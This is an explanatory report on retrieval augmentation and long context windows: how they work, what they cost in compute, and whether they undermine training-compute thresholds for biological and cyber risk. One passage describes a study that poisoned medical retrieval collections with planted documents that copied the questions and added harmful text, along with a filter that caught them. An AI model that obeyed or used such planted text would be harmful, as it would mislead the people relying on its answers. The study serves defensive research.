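# Retrieval augmentation and long context windows: cheap additions at test time and their bearing on biological and cyber risk

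## Training compute, test time and the argument about risk

Retrieval augmentation and long context windows are two ways of giving an AI language model information that was not in its training data. In retrieval augmentation, software searches an outside collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds what it finds to the model's input. A long context window lets the user put documents into the input directly, sometimes several books at once. Commercial AI products commonly use both techniques to answer questions about recent news or a company's own files.

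The European Union, and for a time the United States, chose which AI models to scrutinize by the amount of computation used to train them. Retrieval augmentation and long context windows add little to that amount. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues that a model can therefore become more dangerous, particularly for biological and cyber attacks, with little change in the measure regulators use.

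### Weights, tokens and the two stages of a model's life

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular architecture. Researchers also call these numbers weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the developer's computers run the model over trillions of tokens, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjust the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Anything the model can do with French grammar or organic chemistry before anyone gives it a document to read comes from these adjustments.

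Inference, or test time, begins when the developer stops adjusting the weights and puts the model to use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also divide a model's life into development and deployment, and point out that many copies of one model can run during deployment. Each copy reads the user's input, produces a token, adds that token to what it has read, and repeats. The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account while it does this. A fact in an answer can therefore come from the weights, which hold what the model learned in training, or from supplied information, which a person or a piece of software put in the input.

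### What training and running a model cost

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations needed to produce a model's weights. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, by Heim and Koessler's calculation. At that rate, performing 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

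Two working formulas, both from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), give the cost of a dense model, meaning one in which every weight takes part in processing every token. For each token the computer multiplies each weight by some intermediate value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with P parameters needs about 2 × P operations per token. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, in which the computer works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which brings a training token to 6 × P. With D training tokens in all:

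- training the model ≈ 6 × P × D operations
- running the model ≈ 2 × P operations for each token it reads or writes

The European Commission (2025) gives a formula for training compute in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which yields about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the same model takes 7.6 billion operations per token, so reading a book of 100,000 tokens takes about 7.6 × 10^14 operations, or one hundred-millionth of the training compute. Model size cancels out of this comparison, so processing n tokens takes n/(3D) of the training compute, where D is the number of training tokens. Running a model therefore uses as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

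The short formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to the others in the window, which grows with the length of the input. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this computation as a small part of the total so long as the model's width (the count of numbers that represent one token inside it) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. For a width of 4,096, the limit is about 49,000 tokens, so the formulas understate the compute needed for very long inputs. The European Commission's guidelines use the total number of parameters instead of the width, a condition that practically any large model would meet with any window. Even if the formulas understated the compute tenfold, the book in the example would need only a ten-millionth of the training compute. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, need a separate adjustment.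 For these models, *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, uses the parameter count of the dense model on which they build.

### Why governments count training compute

Governments chose training compute mainly because it correlates with capability. Scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of different sizes, relate training compute to a model's loss (its average prediction error), and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that each of these relationships is imprecise and that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute also has administrative advantages. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and its data before training begins,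 when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the design or the data. A high threshold also spares small firms, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million on their 2024 assumptions. For these reasons, they want the threshold to serve only as a first filter, with safeguards chosen according to capability tests.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required developers above it to give the government information including the results of their safety tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the United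 States has since revoked the order, that the European threshold remains in force, and that neither text attaches any obligation to inference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 around 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold and none was known to exceed the American one. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example falls below the European threshold by a factor of more than 100.

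### More computation or more information

Once training is over, there are two quite different things that a developer or user can add.

Inference scaling means spending more computation on the same information. A model given a hard mathematics problem can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can attempt the problem a thousand times while a checking program keeps whichever attempt works. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reports that ten times more computation at test time often improves performance as much as three to ten times more computation in pre-training, the long first phase of training. On that basis, a model of 10^24 FLOP with its test-time computation multiplied by 10,000 might perform like a model of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times larger than its official size. Ord adds that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation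 doesn't help, and that the gains are greatest where a solution is easy to verify or a task has many steps. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly find that a hundred to a thousand times more test-time computation usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about a hundred.

Supplied text can give a model facts that it could not work out by reasoning. Suppose a model finished training in January and a software company announces a flaw in one of its products in March. The model could reason for a week without arriving at the version number of the affected release, because the number is neither in its weights nor in the question. It could get the number by reading one paragraph of the company's announcement, which is a few hundred tokens long. Reasoning can uncover some things that nobody supplied, such as the proof of a theorem or a mistake in a program the model has in front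 of it, but not a laboratory measurement or a password.

The two additions also differ in how easily a regulator could detect them. Inference scaling improves results by using more computation, so measuring computation at test time would reveal at least some sign of it. Adding the paragraph about the software flaw barely changes that measurement, and the paragraph's effect depends entirely on its content. Commercial products combine the two, as when a model searches the web, reads twenty pages and reasons over them at length. Measuring how much each contributes requires an experiment that holds one of them constant.

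Most of the literature on governing AI at test time concerns computation. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways around a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), reusing existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using extra computation at inference. None of the four involves giving a finished model a new document. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends that any measure of performance include inference compute, but this would do little to capture the effect of a short but important document. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulators because of inference scaling, fine-tuning and changes in model architecture. Ansari's account of how capability moves to deployment comes somewhat closer to covering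 supplied information, since it includes software that connects a model to memory, outside resources and tools, and a search engine is one such tool.

### Hooker's argument

A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, the skill of finding holes in a program's defences can be used to repair them or to break in. The American order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models" for this reason. Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the other means at hand, such as a search engine, so a model's ability to explain a step does not by itself show uplift. If 30 people in 100 could complete a step with a search engine alone, and 40 in 100 could complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift would be ten percentage points.

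Hooker's essay makes several arguments against compute thresholds. She argues that nobody can yet predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that better data and methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Those arguments concern how much ability a developer gets out of a given amount of training. Her argument about retrieval and long context, made in a few sentences of section 3.1.1, differs because it applies to a model whose weights don't change.

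1. Both techniques add very little training compute. Developers often attach a retrieval system after training is over, and such systems, she writes, "contribute minimal or no FLOP". Lengthening the context window often takes minimal FLOP too.
2. Both can greatly improve performance. Retrieval gives a model search and outside knowledge. A long window admits entire books, which helps with specialised tasks; her example is Google's Gemini, whose window held 2 million tokens at the time.
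3. The information that they bring in matters for biological and cyber threats. Retrieval can raise "risks which depend on up-to-date knowledge such as biorisk and cybersecurity threats", and a user can place sensitive biological data in a long window.
4. Training compute can therefore cease to indicate risk. The count of FLOP can become "irrelevant if sensitive biological data can be passed at inference time".

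Hooker classes retrieval augmentation and long context windows as "inference-time compute", along with repeated sampling and chains of reasoning, because they give the model more tokens to process. But the third step of her argument depends on what the tokens contain and hardly at all on how many there are, so it is an argument about supplied information rather than compute. That step also combines two different cases. A notice of a software flaw is useful to an attacker because it is new, even if it is public from the first day, whereas a sensitive biological dataset is useful because few people have it, even if it is years old.

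The conclusion is qualified by "can" and "if", so training compute may still be a fair guide to most models, most of the time, and the four steps don't imply that models above a threshold are safe. The argument challenges the inference from low training compute to low risk. For the possible danger to become an actual one, some further assumptions must hold, which Hooker does not spell out. A model below the threshold must be good enough to use difficult technical material when given it. Any training the developer gave the model to refuse dangerous requests must fail to stop it. The person must also be able to get the material, and someone who already holds a sensitive dataset has it with or without an AI model, so the model adds danger only to the extent that it helps that person do more than they could have done with the data alone.

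## How retrieval augmentation works and what it costs

The simplest form of retrieval augmentation leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a search engine whose results the model reads. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "retrieve and read" in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. In newer systems the model runs the searches itself, and training it to do so can take thousands of hours of computing. Hooker's first premise, that retrieval adds minimal or no FLOP, may therefore hold for the simple design but not for models trained to search.

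### From a collection of documents to the model's input

A software company might want a model to answer questions about its security notices, manuals and internal reports. Software first splits these documents into passages, usually a few hundred tokens long, because a whole manual would leave no room for anything else in the input. A passage with the words "version 4.2 is affected" is of little use if the product is named only in the previous passage, so many systems let neighbouring passages overlap or copy the document's title into each one.

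An encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder is a language model, usually far smaller than the one that writes the answer. Developers often train it on pairs of questions and matching documents. As Xian and colleagues explain, the aim is to raise the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. After enough training, "authentication bypass" and "a flaw that lets strangers log in" have similar vectors, although they share no words.

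Researchers call this dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, usually done with a formula called BM25, compares the words themselves and gives more weight to rare ones. Xian and colleagues report that dense retrievers do better in several domains, including healthcare. Sparse retrieval is still good at finding exact strings, such as version numbers, so many systems run both and merge the results.

The software stores the vectors in an index. An encoder turns each question into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors have the highest inner product with it. It can compare the question with every passage in a collection of a few million. For larger collections, the index usually groups similar vectors so a search examines only the most promising groups. This is much faster but sometimes misses the best passage.

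The first search is less accurate because the encoder processes each passage in advance, without seeing the question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the top hundred or so passages and scores how well they match. Reranking is more accurate than comparing vectors but far too slow to apply to the whole collection. The software then places the highest-scoring passages in the language model's input with the question, often adding their titles and an instruction to answer from them.

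### The cost of the plain design

Take a collection of a billion tokens, cut into two million passages of 500 tokens each. The encoder and the reranker have 100 million parameters each, a vector has 768 numbers, and the model that writes the answers has 70 billion parameters. With the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the costs are roughly these:

| Step | How often | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
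| Encoding the whole collection | once | 2 × 10^17 |
| Encoding a question of 20 tokens | every question | 4 × 10^9 |
| Comparing it with all two million vectors | every question | 3 × 10^9 |
| Reranking 100 passages | every question | 1 × 10^13 |
| Reading the best 20 passages (10,000 tokens) | every question | 1.4 × 10^15 |

Encoding the collection takes about one fifty-millionth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 chip could do it in about eleven minutes at its rated speed. The vectors take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Training the encoder from scratch on 100 billion tokens would take only 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and most users download a pretrained one.

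Nearly all the compute used to answer a question goes to the large model reading the passages. The system would have to answer about seven billion questions before this reading added up to 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds leave out this computation because it happens at test time, and the answering model's training compute doesn't change. Hooker is right about this design, and her phrase "minimal or no FLOP" is if anything cautious.

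### Retrieval inside training

The plain design is now very common, but early systems trained the model and the retriever together. In REALM, which Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, the model used passages from Wikipedia to fill in words missing from a text. If a passage made the right word more probable, training adjusted the encoder so that the passage would score higher next time. But each adjustment made the stored vectors slightly out of date, so the system had to encode the whole collection again every few hundred training steps. For the billion-token collection above, a hundred such refreshes would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

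Patrick Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in a paper the same year. They combined a pretrained retriever with a pretrained text-generating model and trained the two together on questions and answers. In the retriever, they adjusted only the question encoder and left the passage vectors fixed, which avoided REALM's refreshes.

DeepMind's RETRO (2021) used a larger collection, of about two trillion tokens. It kept the encoder fixed and fed the retrieved text into the model through extra layers inside the network instead of through the ordinary input. A developer could build these layers in from the start or add them to an existing model with a small amount of further training. Encoding two trillion tokens with the example's 100-million-parameter encoder would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/25,000 of the European threshold.

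All three designs need access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, but it can put passages into the input of almost any model. Once models became good at using text in their input, developers had much less reason to train retrieval into them.

### What retrieval can supply, and how it fails

Retrieval is most obviously useful for facts newer than the model. When the software company issues a notice, its system needs to encode only that notice and can then use it to answer the next question. Retrieval is also useful for private collections, such as a hospital's records, that were not in the model's training data. Xian and colleagues note that privacy law may restrict training on such data.

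Rare details are a less clear-cut case, because larger models hold more of them in their weights. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, without letting them search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of the questions, against an average of 1.5% for a group of much smaller models with public weights. So retrieval supplies more missing knowledge to a small model than to a large one, which matters for an argument about models below a compute threshold.

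Retrieval can also show where an answer came from. *DR Tulu* (2025) reproduces the instructions for one research system, which require the model to tag every substantial claim with the identifier of the search result that supports it and forbid it to invent identifiers. A reader can then open the source. A model that answers from its weights has no search result to cite, and if asked for a source, it may produce a plausible reference that doesn't exist.

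Retrieval fails most often by missing the right passage. If the first search doesn't include that passage among its hundred candidates, a reranker can't recover it, and the model may answer from its weights without any sign that something is missing. Retrieval can also return a wrong passage. A high inner product indicates that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may still be false or out of date. For example, last year's notice about a product may rank as high as this year's.

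Xian and colleagues showed that a document can closely resemble a question without being useful. They copied medical questions, added unrelated or harmful text to each copy, and planted the results in collections of medical documents. They tried 225 combinations of collection, retriever, question set and added text, and counted a success when the planted document was among the first two results. In one typical combination, which used a textbook collection, a retriever built for medicine and a set of examination questions, 78% of the planted documents succeeded. Rewording the questions first did little to stop them. The added text usually moved the document's vector at right angles to the question's vector, so the inner product of the two stayed high, while the genuine passages were often not very close to the question. The researchers also built a filter that caught nearly all the planted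 documents, so an operator who expects this attack can guard against it.

A single search may not be enough to answer a question when no one passage contains all the information needed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, construct an example from three news items. The question asks which buyer at an aerospace fair named after a city placed as many firm orders as options. It identifies the city by a museum with a pyramid in front of it and by a public nuisance that made the authorities summon transport operators. The answer is Riyadh Air, which ordered 25 Airbus aircraft at the 2025 Paris Air Show, with options on 25 more. The item that lists the orders mentions neither the museum nor the nuisance, so a search using the question's words is unlikely to find it. Someone has to work out that the city is Paris and then search again.

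### Models that run their own searches

A search agent is a model that runs this second search, and as many more as the question requires. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the process as a loop. The model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as a search query or a request to open a web page. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and repeats these steps until it writes its answer. Alibaba's agent can also run small programs, search Google Scholar and read files.

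Pang and colleagues distinguish this from standard retrieval because the model must decide for itself what to look for, when to stop and how to treat conflicting sources. In *OpenSeeker-v2*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) allow their agent up to 200 commands per question and train it on example searches that average about 65 steps. Filling the agent's 256,000-token window once would take a 70-billion-parameter model about 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, some 26 times as much as the twenty passages in the plain design, excluding the extra computation needed to relate so many tokens to one another. When the window is nearly full, agents commonly write a summary and continue from it. Alibaba's agent can keep only the question, a running report and the latest result.

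An ordinary model can follow this loop if its instructions explain the commands, but it may do so badly. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on three tests of writing research reports. With plain retrieval, where the software does the searching, the model averaged 43.3 points. With search tools but no special training, it averaged slightly less, 40.6. After training as a search agent, it averaged 68.3. Almost all the benefit of the agent design therefore came from training, which counts toward a compute threshold.

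### What it takes to train a search agent

Developers train search agents in up to three stages. Some begin with continued pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text about planning, searching and using tools. Most then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate complete, successful searches. Many finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

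Reinforcement learning for search takes a lot of computing time because each attempt is long. According to *REDSearcher* (2026), practice attempts often reach 128,000 tokens, and the model has to wait for search engines and web pages. Computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. At the low end, *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports training a small agent with the equivalent of about ten days on one RTX 3090, a gaming card. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) reports 33 training runs on search questions that took a total of 1,594 GPU-hours on data-centre chips, or about 48 per run.

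Agents that write long reports take more compute to train. Zhu and colleagues used 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for theirs, and they put the figure for DR Tulu, a comparable agent built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, at 9,700. That works out to about $1,700 for their agent and at least $30,000 for DR Tulu.

Much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, the stage that takes little compute. Zhu and colleagues' model rose from 40.6 to 60.8 points after about three GPU-hours of fine-tuning on 200 example searches, and the 750 GPU-hours that followed added 7.5 more. On BrowseComp, the agent in *Glasseek* went from 18.3% to 55.5% with fine-tuning alone and to 61.6% with reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a model of 30 billion parameters on 10,600 example searches, and it scored 46.0% on BrowseComp, against 43.4% for Alibaba's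 agent of the same size, which had gone through all three stages.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that takes more computation, still matters on some tests. On Seal-0, where search results are noisy or misleading, Pang and colleagues' agent gained nearly 16 points from reinforcement learning and only about 5 from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's small compute requirement also depends on larger models. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from 200 example searches produced by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the three GPU-hours don't include the computation that went into GPT-5.1. BrowseComp scores may also be somewhat inflated, because an agent on the open web can come across the test's answers. When Pang and colleagues blocked the sites that host them, one agent's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, though most agents lost less than 3 points.

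Large companies do the heaviest training. Su and colleagues at Alibaba continued pre-training their model on about 300 billion tokens before any fine-tuning. The model uses 3.3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure is probably several times higher because the texts were long. This is at least thirty thousand times the compute needed to encode the billion-token collection.

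The Chinese company DeepSeek has increased the compute it uses after pre-training, relative to pre-training itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training and 5,000, or about 0.2% as much, for all later training to shape the model's behaviour. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), that later stage used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Search is one of six specialised fields, including mathematics and programming, that share this compute, so it accounts for only part of the total. Even so, 10% of the earlier model's pre-training would be 266,000 GPU-hours, 27 times the amount used for DR Tulu's reinforcement learning.

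### How far the first premise holds

"Minimal or no FLOP" therefore understates the work of training search agents, but it is more accurate as a claim about thresholds, because learning to search will not carry a model that is well below a threshold over it. Zhu and colleagues' 750 hours on A100 chips used at most 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP, even if no time was lost waiting for search results. That is about one twelve-thousandth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DR Tulu's 9,700 hours, on chips three times as fast, would come to at most about a three-hundredth. An addition of 10%, as at DeepSeek, could carry a model over the threshold only if its training had already used more than about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

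The training also makes a model better at searching any collection, which is different from what the third step of Hooker's argument is about. Zhu and colleagues trained their agent on local copies of Wikipedia and a library of scientific papers, then tested it with live Google searches, which it had not used in training. Connecting such an agent to another collection, whether a company's manuals or a database of pathogens, requires no further training. The person who connects it doesn't need to have paid for the earlier training either, because Pang and colleagues and Du and colleagues have published their agents' weights for anyone to download.

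## How context windows are lengthened and what it costs

A search agent works within a limited context window by choosing what to put in it, and a longer window reduces the need to choose. The developer pays once for the extra training that lengthens the window, and whoever runs the model pays for every long input. Hooker's first premise concerns only the training cost.

### Attention and the square of the length

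Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Much of the work in each layer treats every token separately. Attention is the part that lets one token affect another. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, set out the standard calculation. From each token the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point:

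- score of token j for token i: s(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d, where d is the length of the vectors
- weight of token j: exp(s(i, j)), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens up to i

The weights add up to one, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose a security notice near the start of the input contains "version 4.2 is affected", and the user asks at the end which version has the flaw. Attention can give the token "4.2" a large weight, which makes its content available where the model writes its answer.

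The first token in the input needs one score and the thousandth needs a thousand. An input of T tokens therefore needs about T²/2 scores in every layer, so doubling the input quadruples the number, while the rest of the layer's work merely doubles. Each score takes about two operations for every unit of the model's width, and using the resulting weight takes two more. For the whole model:

- attention ≈ 2 × layers × width × T² operations to read an input of T tokens

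### Why models fail beyond their training length

The inner product of a query and a key doesn't depend on the positions of the two tokens, so the model needs another way to represent their order. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), described in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023). RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the original version, pair j turns by 10,000^(−2j/d) radians per token, where j is counted from zero and d is the count of numbers in the query or key. When the layer compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the score only through the difference between their angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

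LLaMA, the model that Chen and colleagues extended, has 64 such pairs in each vector. The fastest completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Meta trained LLaMA on inputs of 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest pair covers less than 4% of a turn. By the formula, 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn within that length. At position 4,000, most of these pairs have angles that did not occur in training.

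The loss of accuracy was sudden and severe. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.2 on books at 2,048 tokens and more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as high as an untrained model's. The model could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was only a hundred tokens earlier.

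Chen and colleagues explain this by building a score function from the same rotations and fitting it to random points, so that it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Beyond that distance, it exceeded 8,000. The weights depend on the exponential of the scores, so a token with such a high score receives practically all the weight, leaving almost none for a useful token nearby.

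Newer models' performance can decline more gradually when inputs exceed their context window. *Jet-Long* (2026) tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with a 256,000-token window on RULER, a group of tests that includes finding planted facts and following chains of references. Without any method to extend its window, the model scored 67 on inputs twice as long as the window and 27 on inputs four times as long.

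### Rescaling the positions

Training a model further on longer texts lengthens its context window slowly if nothing else changes. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA on longer inputs for more than 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), and its effective window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

Their alternative, position interpolation, squeezes the positions of a long input into the range the model already knows. If f(x, m) is the rotated form of vector x at position m, L is the old window and L′ the new one, the new rule is:

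- f′(x, m) = f(x, m × L / L′)

To extend a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the software divides each position by four, so token 8,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 used to have. This creates positions such as 2,000.25, which were also absent from the model's training, but they lie between familiar ones and the rotations change smoothly. Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound on the resulting scores that is about 600 times smaller than the bound for unfamiliar distances. Before any further training, perplexity at 8,192 tokens was below 20. After 200 training steps, it was better than the original model's at 2,048. With 1,000 steps, they extended the 7-billion-parameter model to 32,768 tokens, with a perplexity of 6.8 at that length. Its performance on short texts got slightly worse.

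Position interpolation slows every pair equally, which makes it harder to tell which of two adjacent words came first. In the fastest pair, neighbouring tokens normally differ by 57 degrees (one radian), but a sixteenfold extension reduces that to less than four degrees. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that earlier models extended this way began to degrade beyond a factor of about eight, although Chen and colleagues' perplexities were still improving at sixteen.

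YaRN treats fast and slow pairs differently. If a pair turned by θ per token before and the window grows by a factor of s, its new rate is:

- θ′ = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ

For LLaMA models, YaRN fully slows a pair that completes less than one turn in the old window (γ = 0) and doesn't slow a pair that completes more than 32 turns (γ = 1). Between these limits, γ rises steadily with the number of turns. YaRN also multiplies all the attention scores by about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension, which sharpens the differences among the weights.

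Peng and colleagues found that a version of YaRN that adjusts s as the input grows could more than double a window without fine-tuning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can therefore try it by changing a few lines of software. YaRN is still in use. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a window of 128,000 tokens from training, which YaRN extends to 256,000.

### The late training stage and its price

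Developers of large models usually combine a change to the rotations with a late stage of training on long documents. Most of pre-training uses short inputs because attention takes a lot of computation on long ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta raised the base in the RoPE formula from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows the rotation of every pair except the fastest. It then lengthened the window of its 405-billion-parameter model from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages. Before each increase, Meta checked that the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could find a sentence hidden anywhere in an input of the current length.

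The amount of training reported varies widely. Chen and colleagues' 1,000 steps used 128 inputs each, or about 4 billion tokens in total for the 32,768-token window. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 64,000 tokens in 400 steps, using about 1.7 billion tokens, and then to 128,000 in another 200 steps. They estimate that the extension needs less than about 0.1% of the original pre-training data. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the 400 steps require roughly 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, including attention. A single A100 chip could do this in less than a week at its rated speed, though real training runs well below that speed.

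Meta used far more, about 800 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the model's total training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about a fifth of the European threshold. But much of this was also ordinary training, because the model kept learning from those tokens, and Meta could have used short texts instead. The length itself only adds compute for attention. By the formula above, that increases the compute per token by at most about two-thirds at 128,000 tokens, so the longer window accounts for no more than about 3% of the total.

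DeepSeek's accounts are easier to read because they list extension separately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 119,000 of the 2,788,000 training GPU-hours for extension, or 4.3%, which cost $238,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used YaRN in two phases of 1,000 steps each, first with a window of 32,000 tokens and then with one of 128,000. Together they processed about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total. Each token therefore took about five times as many GPU-hours as in pre-training, probably in large part because of attention.

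In 2026, several developers extended models to about a million tokens with a similar amount of text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on an Nvidia model, reports a final stage of 33 billion tokens, with 92% of the training steps at the full length of 1,048,576 tokens. Nvidia kept the other 8% at 4,096 tokens so the model would not get worse at short tasks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes an extension stage of about 101 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a run of some 27 trillion.

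Other developers used a larger share of their training tokens to lengthen the context window. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion tokens for the stage that extended the window to a million tokens, though that stage also trained the model on examples of reasoning and tool use. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists the last trillion of 27 trillion tokens for the stage with a 256,000-token window.

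Part of the work is preparing suitable training texts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes four training phases of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. Most of the tokens came from the developers' ordinary training mixture, and the rest came from long documents and artificial exercises, which the developers made by inserting questions and answers into a long document. This stage teaches the model to use distant text more than it teaches new facts. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of texts made little difference to their own, much shorter extension.

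A model can also lose its ability to handle long inputs during later training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model's RULER score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5 after a later stage of training at 256,000 tokens. After the developers added 9 billion tokens of long-input training, it scored 81.0. A developer who lengthens a window early may therefore have to repeat part of the extension training.

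### One model and one very long prompt

A dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the same shape as the middle-sized Llama 3, takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train on 15 trillion tokens. Extending it with 20 billion tokens, in sequences of 128,000 tokens, would take nearly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of pre-training. Of that, the work with the weights takes 8.4 × 10^21 by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and attention takes about 1.0 × 10^22.

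A million-token window would take more compute. If the developer used 33 billion tokens, as Nvidia did, but kept ordinary attention in every layer, the extension would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2.3% of pre-training compute.

For a user of the extended model, the length of the input matters much more:

| Input length (tokens) | Work with the weights (FLOP) | Attention (FLOP) | Memory for keys and values |
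|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 330 GB |

At 10,000 tokens, the length of the twenty retrieved passages in the earlier example, attention accounts for a small share of the computation. It equals the rest of the computation at about 107,000 tokens and makes up nine-tenths of the total at a million. The million-token prompt is a hundred times as long as the twenty passages, but reading it takes nearly a thousand times as much computation, about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Search therefore still saves a great deal of computation when it finds the right passages.

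One A100 chip running at its rated speed would need about an hour and a quarter to process the prompt. Roughly seven million such prompts would use as much compute as a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for that run, each prompt would cost about a dollar.

### Storing the context and cutting the bill

The model stores the key and value of every token in every layer so that it does not have to recompute them for each token of its answer. This store is called the KV cache. The Llama 3 models shrink it by letting groups of queries share the same keys and values. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, 64 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value is a vector of 128 numbers. Each token therefore adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128, or about 164,000, numbers to the cache, which take up 328 kilobytes at two bytes each.

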